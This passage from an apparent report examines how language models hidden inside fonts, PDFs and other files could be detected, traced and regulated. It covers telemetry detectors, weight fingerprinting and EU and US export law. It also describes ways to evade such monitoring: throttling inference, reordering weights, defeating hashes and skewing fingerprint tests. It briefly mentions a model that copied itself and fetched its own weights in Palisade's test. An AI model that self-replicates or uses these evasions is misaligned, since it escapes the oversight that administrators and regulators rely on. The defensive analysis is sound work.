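Most research on recognising AI workloads concerns data centres. Governments may one day limit the training of very large models, and inspectors would need to know what a company's processors are doing without reading its data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia graphics processors already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their program used these measurements to distinguish training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. They tested nine kinds of processor, including one in a laptop.

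That result does not carry over directly, because an embedded model runs but does no training. Rahman and Tajdari's program would correctly label it "not training", the same label it gives video processing and an idle machine. Their false alarm rate of 3.06% would also be too high for an office. A detector of running models that checked every half-minute and had the same rate would raise about 29 false alarms a day on a computer used for eight hours.

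Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, came closer to the right distinction by separating training, inference and non-AI work. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor, and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. From 930 recordings, their program identified the type of work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were new to it. The models had between 4 and 21 billion parameters, and the non-AI work consisted of 25 tasks.

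However, all the measurements came from one processor running one task at a time. The advantage of a probe is that software on the computer cannot falsify its readings. An inspector can justify installing one in a data centre, but a company would be unlikely to attach one to every employee's laptop.

Other experiments show that a model's activity leaks out in several ways:

| Work | Measurement | Result | Main limit |
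| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *HAWC-Leak* (2026) | Power use of a test board | Identified every workload correctly | Only one workload active at a time |
| *PAGE404* (2026) | Delays when the computer moves blocks of memory | Up to 94% accuracy for language models, 89% for ordinary processor workloads | Chose from a set of known workloads |
| WAVE, as Rahman and Tajdari describe it | Detailed counters in the graphics processor | Told kinds of inference apart with 87–93% accuracy | Made programs take 13 to 54 times as long |

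*PAGE404* describes an attack in which a spying program identifies what someone else is running on the same machine. A defender could in principle make the same measurements. The paper's result for ordinary processors is relevant because llama.ttf and llm.pdf do not use a graphics processor. But choosing between known workloads is easier than finding one unknown model among everything that people do on an office computer.

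Monitoring can also interfere with legitimate work. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), the methods that measured continuously used a significant amount of the graphics processor's memory. This leaves less memory for a model being run legitimately, so its owner may have to use a more heavily quantised version.

These studies show that measurements can reveal a neural network under controlled conditions. None of them tested a language model inside a font, a document or any other carrier file, so they give no detection rate for embedded models.

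### What counts as normal

A monitor can also learn what a computer usually does and raise an alarm at anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) shows how much this depends on the examples of normal work. In its tests, the operator of a graphics processor declared what the processor would run, and a program learned the pattern of the supply current during that work. A second set of recordings determined how unusual the current had to be to trigger an alarm.

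With complete examples, the program missed none of the 188 test episodes. The researchers then removed two of the three declared kinds of work from both sets of examples. The program treated the missing kinds as suspicious, and the alarm was already on at the start of 164 episodes. When the researchers returned one of the missing kinds, the idle state, to the second set only, the program raised its alarm threshold so far that it missed all 188 episodes.

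That processor had three declared kinds of work, whereas an office computer has hundreds, and they change with every update and new program. Any set of examples will therefore almost certainly be incomplete. The silent kind of failure is worse, because people can mistake the absence of alarms for evidence that nothing is wrong.

An intruder can also make a model less conspicuous by running it slowly. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2019 study in which researchers detected hidden cryptocurrency mining from a processor's performance counters. The researchers expected miners to evade detection by working less, but to earn less as a result. Malware that uses a language model may not face a similar drawback, because it could wait if it needs only a few short answers a day. At one token a second, a 9-billion-parameter model would use 9% of the laptop's memory bandwidth, though it would still occupy 4.5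 GB of memory.

Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, studied small models for use inside malware. They limited themselves to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, on the untested assumption that loading one this small would not alert the victim's monitoring software. At 16 bits per weight, their largest model takes 3 GB of memory, which an administrator could notice on a small machine. A 4-bit version would take about 750 MB, no more than many ordinary applications use. The researchers consider even these models too demanding for widespread use in malware today.

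### Tracing the activity to a file

An administrator who notices high memory or processor use can trace it to a program, but the program itself may be harmless. If an employee opens llm.pdf in Chrome, the computer's list of running programs shows that Chrome is busy. The administrator still has to find out which tab is responsible and what its document contains.

Separate detection rules for each program could narrow the search. A text editor that keeps the processor busy for several seconds after every keystroke is unusual, and so is a PDF viewer that works for ten minutes on a one-page form. To catch polyglots, Kaspersky recommends similar rules that raise an alert when a program opens a type of file it normally does not. It also advises companies to allow only approved applications. This would stop an unapproved llamafile, but not a model that runs inside an approved browser or spreadsheet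 program.

The administrator could also search the memory of the busy program for a GGUF header, a vocabulary or the patterns of weights, since the engine needs the weights in usable form. This can work even if the model is encrypted on disk, although an engine could keep only one layer decrypted at a time and repeat the decryption for every token. Searching several gigabytes of memory also takes time, and the model has to be loaded when the search begins.

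Browsers are the hardest case because they routinely use several gigabytes of memory, and Chrome may be running its own Gemini Nano. Even with the built-in model blocked, a video call or browser game can keep a processor as busy as a language model would.

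## Tracing embedded models and applying the law to them

An administrator who has recovered weights from a file, or from the memory of a busy program, still has to find out which model they belong to and who put them there. The answers also matter legally, because the European Union's AI Act and the United States' 2025 export controls both apply differently depending on how much computation went into training a model and whether its developer published the weights.

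### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. SHA-256, a common type, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. If a recovered file's hash matches one on a publisher's list, the recovered file is almost certainly identical to the published one.

Packing a model into a carrier file produces a new file with a new hash. The weights inside may be unchanged, so an investigator should extract them and hash them separately. How well this works depends on how the carrier stores the weights.

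| Carrier | What the investigator can hash | Would it match the published file? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| llamafile | The GGUF file from the ZIP archive | Yes, if nobody altered the weights |
| llm.pdf | The GGUF file after decoding the base64 text | Yes, if nobody altered the weights |
| llama.ttf | The `Wasm` table, which also contains the engine | No, unless the investigator can separate the weights and restore the original format |
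| Photographs | The output of the right extractor | Yes, if every bit survived |
| GPT-2 workbook | Numbers in cells | No, because Excel stores them differently |

Quantisation changes nearly every byte of a model, so the hash of a 4-bit copy won't match the hash of the 16-bit original. An investigator who suspects a particular model can quantise the original with the same tool and settings and compare the result with the copy. This should work if the tool always produces the same output, but the investigator may have to try dozens of versions and settings.

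Hashes are also easy to evade. Flipping the last bit of a single weight completely changes the hash, but the model behaves the same. A mismatch is therefore almost no evidence that a model is new, though a match is still strong evidence of which model a file contains.

### Signatures

A publisher can sign a file's hash with a secret key to show who made the file, which the hash alone does not show. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard format for signing models, which it describes as a record of a model's origin and integrity. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the related Sigstore project also keeps a public log of signing events that anyone can check a signature against.

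In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user checks a model's signature by running a command and supplying the model, the signature file and the identity of the supposed signer. Opening the model does not trigger this check. The signature is in a separate file called model.sig, according to ralphbean in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, so a person who copies only the weights into a font leaves it behind. HarfBuzz and PDF viewers can start an embedded engine without a signature.

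An investigator who recovers the exact original weights can still download the publisher's signature and check the weights against it. Quantising the weights makes this check fail, just as tampering would. Whoever quantised the model can sign the new version, but that signature proves only who made the copy.

A valid signature also does not mean a model is safe. The OpenSSF software accepts certificates that signers issue to themselves, so an attacker can sign a malicious model. The user has to decide whether to trust the signer.

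OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that some large model-sharing sites, including NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, have adopted the format. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes extending the idea to tamper-proof records of how a model was made. This would help a company that checks the models it downloads from these sites, but it would do little for an employee who receives a PDF by email and has no reason to think it contains a model.

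### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of a product's components, usually in one of two standard formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. For an AI model, it can include the training datasets and the base model the developer started from. ralphbean distinguishes a bill of materials from a signature, which concerns integrity and authenticity, and from a provenance statement, which describes how the model was built.

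The producer writes the bill of materials, so someone who hides a model in a document will leave the model out. A bill of materials is more useful for ruling out harmless cases. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the company's 2,002 computers containing weights had them from a browser. If the browser's bill of materials gave a hash for each version of its model, the company could exclude those computers automatically and look at the other two.

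### Comparing the weights

If the hashes do not match, an investigator can test whether the recovered weights descend from a known model. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new text) usually changes each weight only a little. Models that started from different random numbers have unrelated weights, even if they give similar answers.

The simplest way to compare the two lists of weights is to calculate their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. This fails if the weights have been reordered. For example, the weights 0.3, −0.1 and 0.8 have a similarity of 1 with themselves but only 0.18 with the same weights in the order 0.8, 0.3, −0.1. An embedder could use the harmless reordering that Wood and Stringer described, so a reliable test has to undo the reordering or measure something that does not depend on the order.

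*modelDNA* (2026) compares a sample of the weights. Its developers first tested it on models they had generated, including fine-tuned models, 16-bit copies and independent models with the same architecture. They report no false positives and an AUROC of 1.0, meaning every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. This test was easier than real-world use because the developers chose which models to include.

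For a harder test, they assembled LineageBench from 15 published models in six families. They identified each model's parent from the publishers' technical reports and release notes, not from the label uploaders use to name the parent, because the tool is meant to check that label. The benchmark has 13 true pairs and 107 false ones. With only 107 false pairs, a tool that raised no false alarms in the test could still have an actual false alarm rate of almost 3%.

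Neither count includes quantised copies. *modelDNA* is supposed to abstain on these, and its developers check that separately. Abstaining is sensible for a tool that should avoid false accusations, but most of the larger embedded models are quantised. Of the known cases, llama.ttf would be one of the easier ones to compare because it stores its weights at 32 bits.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tests models closer to the small ones that people embed. It compares seven methods, including cosine similarity and the paper's own "centered residual signature". One benchmark uses language models with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, as was the model in llama.ttf. Another uses small networks that predict numbers. From each of two originals, the researchers made 15 descendants by fine-tuning, adding noise to the weights, removing 30% of them, or quantising them to 8 bits.

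The researchers also made distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's outputs without receiving its weights, and counted them as unrelated. A company that suspects someone of copying its model may disagree with this classification, because a test could correctly return "unrelated" for a model that had learned everything from the company's own.

The language-model benchmark has only 21 related and 24 unrelated pairs. A method that made no mistakes on the 24 unrelated pairs could still have a false-match rate of up to about 12%, which is far too high if an investigator compares one suspect model with hundreds of candidates.

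A p-value is easier to use in a dispute than a similarity score, because it gives the probability that two independently trained models would look at least this similar. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates one from the weights, and the developer does not have to plant a mark in advance. In its most general setting, however, the test does not guarantee exact p-values. It also shows only that two models are related, not which one came from the other.

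### Comparing the answers

An investigator who cannot extract the weights may still be able to use the model. Anyone can type prompts into llm.pdf or into a text editor with llama.ttf and read the answers.

Some developers plant fingerprints in a model by training it to give unusual answers to secret prompts. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to give answers that are unlikely but not absurd. An investigator then tries several of the secret prompts and counts the matching answers. Tests with 1,024 fingerprints and 14 public models that did not contain them showed that an ordinary model would usually give the secret answer much less than 10% of the time. About 10 prompts were enough for a good balance between misses and false alarms.

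If an ordinary model had a full 10% chance of matching each answer, independently of the others, its chance of matching at least five out of ten would be about 0.16%. Even in llm.pdf, at 5 seconds per token, ten 20-token prompts with one-token answers would take only about 18 minutes. But the paper warns that someone who controls how the program picks tokens can reduce the number of matches.

The method works only if the developer planted fingerprints before release. *RAFP* (2025) does not need planted fingerprints. It searches for strange prompts that already produce a stable answer in the original model. Fine-tuning mostly affects how a model handles common language, so its responses to very rare prompts should stay the same. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often two models give the same output to ordinary prompts. No fixed percentage proves a relationship,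 so the test checks whether a model agrees more often with its suspected parent than with unrelated models. If it agrees with the suspected parent on 60 of 200 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 24, the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

The strongest published figures come from a test that uses the order of the training data. Models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) measures the probability a suspect model assigns to each training example and checks whether it tends to be higher for examples that came later in the known model's training. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo that were tested.

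That test needs the exact order of the training data, which most companies keep secret. The models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for a story model with 15 million, which remembers less. Guo and colleagues hid a secret network in another model. All these methods would examine only the public model, so they can't trace a network hidden this way until someone finds its key.

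Even a perfect match identifies only the base model, not the person who embedded it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded over one billion times and are the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Finding Qwen in a suspicious file therefore narrows the search very little. The file's history, such as the email it came with, is probably a better lead.

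### Estimating the training computation

Once an investigator knows the model, its size and training data give an estimate of the number that several laws use:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The model uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many again, so the total is six. For a model with 135 million parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text:

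6 × 135,000,000 × 2,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹

The EU uses thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. The table shows how much text a model would need to reach them.

| Parameters | Tokens to reach 10²³ | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 million | 1,100 trillion | 110,000 trillion |
| 135 million | 120 trillion | 12,000 trillion |
| 9 billion | 1.9 trillion | 185 trillion |
| 27 billion | 0.6 trillion | 62 trillion |

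Quantisation doesn't change these figures, because they describe the training, not the finished file. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the formula counts only those weights. Laguna-S-2.1 therefore counts as an 8-billion-parameter model and would need about 210 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵. The formula also leaves out the computation used by any larger model that wrote the training text.

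### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. They cover models that can do a wide range of tasks, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. As a practical test, the European Commission checks whether a model took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines that set out this test are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

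A company that provides such a model has to meet documentation and transparency requirements. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law may also classify the model as a systemic risk. The company then has to notify the Commission while it is still developing the model, and take steps to make it safe and secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that models under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the basic duties under certain conditions, but not from the additional duties for systemic risk.

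The 15-million-parameter story model is far below the first threshold and can do only one thing, so it is almost certainly not a general-purpose model. Training the 135-million-parameter model in the example took about a sixtieth of the computation needed to reach that threshold. A 9-billion-parameter model passes it after training on 1.9 trillion tokens, which is not much text for a recent model. Reaching the second threshold would take about 100 times as much text. If the developer released the model under a suitable open-source licence, even the basic duties may not apply.

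Models small enough to embed mostly escape the strictest duties because of their size and training. Putting a model in a font doesn't change which duties apply. A developer with duties under the AI Act keeps them even if somebody else later packs the model into a PDF. CADE notes that a model can also fall into the systemic-risk category by meeting criteria in the law other than computation.

The legal position of the person who embeds the model is less clear. The Commission's guidelines set out when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Copying weights into a file involves no training, and quantisation normally involves little or none, so neither seems likely to count as creating a new model. Someone who fine-tunes a model extensively before embedding it has a weaker argument that they are not its provider.

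Other laws apply whatever the model's size. Breaking into a computer is a crime with or without a language model. The privacy complaint about Chrome's weights.bin concerns consent for storing a file, so it would apply equally to any other 4 GB file. But these laws leave a gap because they mostly apply to harmful conduct after it has begun, while the AI Act's top tier is meant to make developers deal with risks in advance. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in Palisade's test, would have needed 62 trillion training tokens to reach that tier on computation alone.

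### The US control on weights, and its withdrawal

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. The weights came under a new category, 4E091. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that this category covered only models whose training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations, and that the department did not believe any existed yet. At six operations per parameter per token, a 9-billion-parameter model would have needed about 1,850 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

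The rule did not apply to published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best published ones, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. A company could fine-tune a published model privately without bringing the result under the rule, as long as the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. Fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, far below that limit.

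A note in the rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), stated that controlled weights from foreign facilities included fine-tuned or quantised versions. An exporter would presumably have needed a licence even for a 4-bit copy of a controlled model inside a document.

In May 2025, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, decided that this announcement was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. According to Pillsbury, the original rule therefore remained legally in effect but unenforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports that the department formally removed most of the original rule, including 4E091, with a new rule on 19 November 2026.

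The replacement regulates hardware. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The requirement could make it harder for those companies to train large models, but it has no effect on a finished 5 GB model that runs on a laptop.

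The government had meanwhile found another way to control particular models. On 12 June 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter treated giving someone access to a model as an export, a claim that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls novel. According to National Law Review, a second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more safeguards.

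The letter relied on a 2018 export control law and existing rules about military intelligence, not on the Diffusion Rule, so the withdrawal of 4E091 probably did not remove that authority. But the order took effect within hours because the models ran on Anthropic's servers, whereas nobody can switch off a llamafile that people have already downloaded.

### Should the law control weights that are already public?

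People who want stricter controls object to the exception for published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the exception left most open-source AI development outside the 2025 rule, although the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from rival countries. A foreign company that could not import a closed model could download an open one instead, which undermines the control on closed models too.

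Enforcement is the main difficulty. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need a physical chokepoint, because inspectors track goods by serial number. The nearest equivalent for model weights is a hash, which changes if even one bit of the weights is altered. A customs officer could not recognise a model embedded in a folder of photographs. Just Security likewise expects controls on open models to be porous, and to damage innovation and American influence.

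An imperfect control could still have some effect. If the law required Hugging Face and similar sites to remove a dangerous model, determined attackers would find other copies, but casual ones might not bother. Malware that downloads its weights from a public site, as the model did in some of Palisade's runs, would need another source. This argument is stronger for a newly released model than for one that has already been downloaded many times.

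The law is stronger still before a model is released. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, and argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Just Security proposes choosing how to release each model according to its risks. Neither approach affects models already released, but those become less useful to attackers as defences improve, and new small models are still getting more capable. If Anthropic's projection is right, the first model able to replicate on cheap devices may not have been released yet.

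One country cannot do this alone. The day after the US government's letter to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, as Lawfare points out. China may soon add controls too. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a draft of 16 October that would add AI models to the country's list of controlled technologies. Until the final version takes effect, exporters have to register before, for example, licensing a listed technology abroad. An open licence that anyone in the world can use might qualify as licensing abroad, but it is not yet clear what counts as exporting a model.

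In the United States, a licence requirement for publishing weights could also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech. A system without a size threshold would require a licence for Jørgensen's story-writing font. A threshold based on training computation would exempt the font, but one as high as the EU's 10²⁵ operations or the former American 10²⁶ would probably exempt Qwen3.6-27B as well.
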